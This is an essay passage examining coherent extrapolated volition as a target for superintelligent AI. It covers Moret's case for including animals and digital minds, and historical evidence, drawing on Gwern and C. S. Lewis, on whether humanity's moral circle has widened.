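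In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not give him what he wants. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred claims that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would conclude that a wiser Fred would be horrified by the murder, so it would not count the murder among the things Fred wants.

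The AI would then look for wishes that people's wiser selves share. In the version Yudkowsky describes first, it would consider how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a mild and confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. People's wiser selves could also replace the procedure with a better one.

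A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the procedure to existing humans and to whatever most of them would predictably want. It recommends coherent extrapolated volition only to developers who are extremely confident they can give an AI a goal that complicated.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that developers with opposite values should all accept this plan. In it, terrorists are about to build a superintelligent AI but worry about making a moral mistake. Anyone else would advise them to consult all of humanity instead of writing their own beliefs into the AI. The terrorists would give the same advice to a developer they considered wicked. Yudkowsky therefore thinks he should follow it too.

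If every developer followed this advice, premise 4 would matter far less, because it would make little difference who built the AI. But only people who fear being wrong would find the argument persuasive. Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by people who just want to take over the world, and these are the projects most likely to produce a controller.

He also wanted to model how people would influence each other, rather than what each would conclude alone. A controller who reflects only with hand-picked advisers is almost as isolated as one who reflects alone.

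#### Would reflection widen the circle?

Yudkowsky expects moral growth in which people would come to see some normal modern practices as crimes, much as they now see slavery. He suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages may be one of them.

He also explains why agreement might favour wide concern. In Belfast, Catholics who hate Protestants and Protestants who hate Catholics want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out. The wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone.

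This argument works only for beings whose wishes the AI consults. The AI would weigh a Catholic's wish to be safe against his neighbour's hatred, but it would ignore a chicken's wish to be safe when people want cheap meat. The procedure might therefore cancel all hatred between nations and still leave people indifferent to chickens.

Yudkowsky imagined a version of this problem in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to be kind, even after reflection. The other 80 per cent could allow anyone with a computer to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. Allowing this would harm none of the six billion people then alive, so they would have no selfish reason to oppose it.

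He nevertheless refused to forbid this outcome in advance, because programmers who wrote in their own moral rules would be taking over the world. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and decide only whether to switch the AI off. Rescuing the tortured beings would then depend on whether the judge's moral circle included them, so premise 4 would apply again.

### Giving animals and digital minds a say

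Under Yudkowsky's plan, the wiser selves of existing humans would decide whether chimpanzees became citizens. Moret objects in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). He asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. The chief executive might come to care about everyone after enough reflection, and men might come to care equally about women, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks a plan that consults only humans puts animals and digital minds in the same position.

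Moret argues that animals and digital minds are in a worse position than excluded humans would be. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and a fish or a digital mind is less like a human than any other human is. People have also confined and killed animals in factory farms for decades. If men had treated everyone else this way on the same scale, it would be much harder to trust wiser versions of those men. Moret therefore proposes "sentientist" coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI directly considers the interests of all sentient beings.

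A civilisation that neglected such beings might cause enormous harm by spreading wild animals to other planets or running simulations full of suffering minds. Moret argues that even a small chance of this is a very strong reason to include them, though he accepts that other reasons could outweigh it.

According to Moret, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that people's preferences already take animals' well-being into account, and that it is hard to justify building an AI that cares about animals more than people do. This is a fair objection to a developer imposing an unpopular view on everyone else. But if animals have moral standing, their claim to protection doesn't depend on how many humans care about them, just as women's claims never depended on men's opinions.

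It is hard in practice to work out what a chicken would want if it knew more. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem about infants. A six-month-old has no idea of becoming an adult, so extrapolating from its mind alone might produce a strange super-infant instead of a grown person. Similarly, a chicken that understood factory farming would no longer have a chicken's mind. The AI could instead protect the interests chickens already have, such as avoiding pain, but its designers would first have to decide what those interests are. Moret cites an argument that designers face such decisions under any plan, because they must settle whose interests count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

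Combining the interests of humans and other animals may be the hardest part. If every insect had as much say as a human, humans would have almost none. If insects had less, someone would have to decide how much.

Even people who have thought for years about the moral standing of animals and AI systems seem reluctant to accept radical conclusions. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three recent books on the subject, including one by Sebo. It argues that all three endorse principles that could put human interests far behind those of animals or AI, yet recommend fairly conservative changes. It is unclear whether further reflection would lead Sebo and the other book writers to accept the radical consequences or give up the principles, so it is also unclear whether more reflection would widen a controller's moral circle.

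### Have moral circles widened over time?

History offers some evidence about how people's views change when they have longer to think. Kirkland and colleagues set out the case that moral concern has expanded. They write that hunter-gatherers are thought to have cared only about their kin and tribe, and that violent deaths fell fivefold with the change to agriculture. Between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century, violent deaths in Europe fell by a further factor of ten to fifty. They link this partly to a growing capacity for reason, as Singer does.

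The decline in violence is good evidence that people now treat each other better, but weaker evidence that they care about more beings. A person may refrain from violence because they fear prison. Animals have also fared very differently, since factory farming expanded enormously in the twentieth century.

The universalism survey is consistent with moral concern slowly widening. If 20-year-olds are more universalist than 80-year-olds because of when they were born, average universalism has been rising by about 4.7 points every 60 years. At that rate, the average would take about 170 years to rise from 37 to 50, the score at which strangers count equally. But people may instead become less universalist as they age, in which case there is no trend. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey done in a single year.

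Growing up and going to school don't reliably widen people's moral concern. American and Spanish adults were more speciesist than children, and graduates in poorer countries were less universalist than other people in those countries. These findings are reasons to doubt that people automatically care about more beings as they learn more, though neither growing up nor going to school is the same as ideal reflection.

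In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that the expansion of moral concern looks impressive partly because people forget who has been excluded. Ancient Greeks consulted gods on matters of state and gave them food, land and works of art. Today, even believers rarely let a sacred place block a profitable building project. Gwern also includes sacred animals, prisoners, fetuses and the dead among those people no longer care about as they once did. The status of infants and fetuses has gone back and forth, with different societies requiring, permitting or banning killing them.

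Some of these cases are weak evidence of narrowing. If there are no gods, no being lost protection when people stopped sacrificing to them. Gwern replies that this makes the theory of expansion true by definition, because every widening is counted as moral progress and every narrowing as a factual correction. That is a fair criticism of how people describe moral history, but it doesn't show that ignoring a nonexistent god is as bad as ignoring a real pig.

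Changes in belief can also make people look kinder than they are. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Nobody would call a man humane for putting away his mousetraps because he thought he had no mice. Likewise, the United States may have stopped executing traitors because few of them could now do the country serious harm. If so, its restraint could disappear in a more dangerous world.

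Counting who is in the circle of moral concern also misses changes in how much weight each member gets. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* notes that men rarely treated women as having no moral standing, so much of women's progress came from their interests being given more weight. It adds that people have sometimes given beings negative weight, treating the destruction of enemy soldiers or swarms of insects as good in itself.

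History supports the claim that many humans who once counted for little now count for more. It doesn't establish a general tendency that would lead any controller to include animals and machines. Lewis's point about witches also suggests how a controller's circle could shrink without any change in its moral principles. If the controller became convinced that digital minds feel nothing, it could stop protecting billions of them and believe it had merely corrected a mistake.
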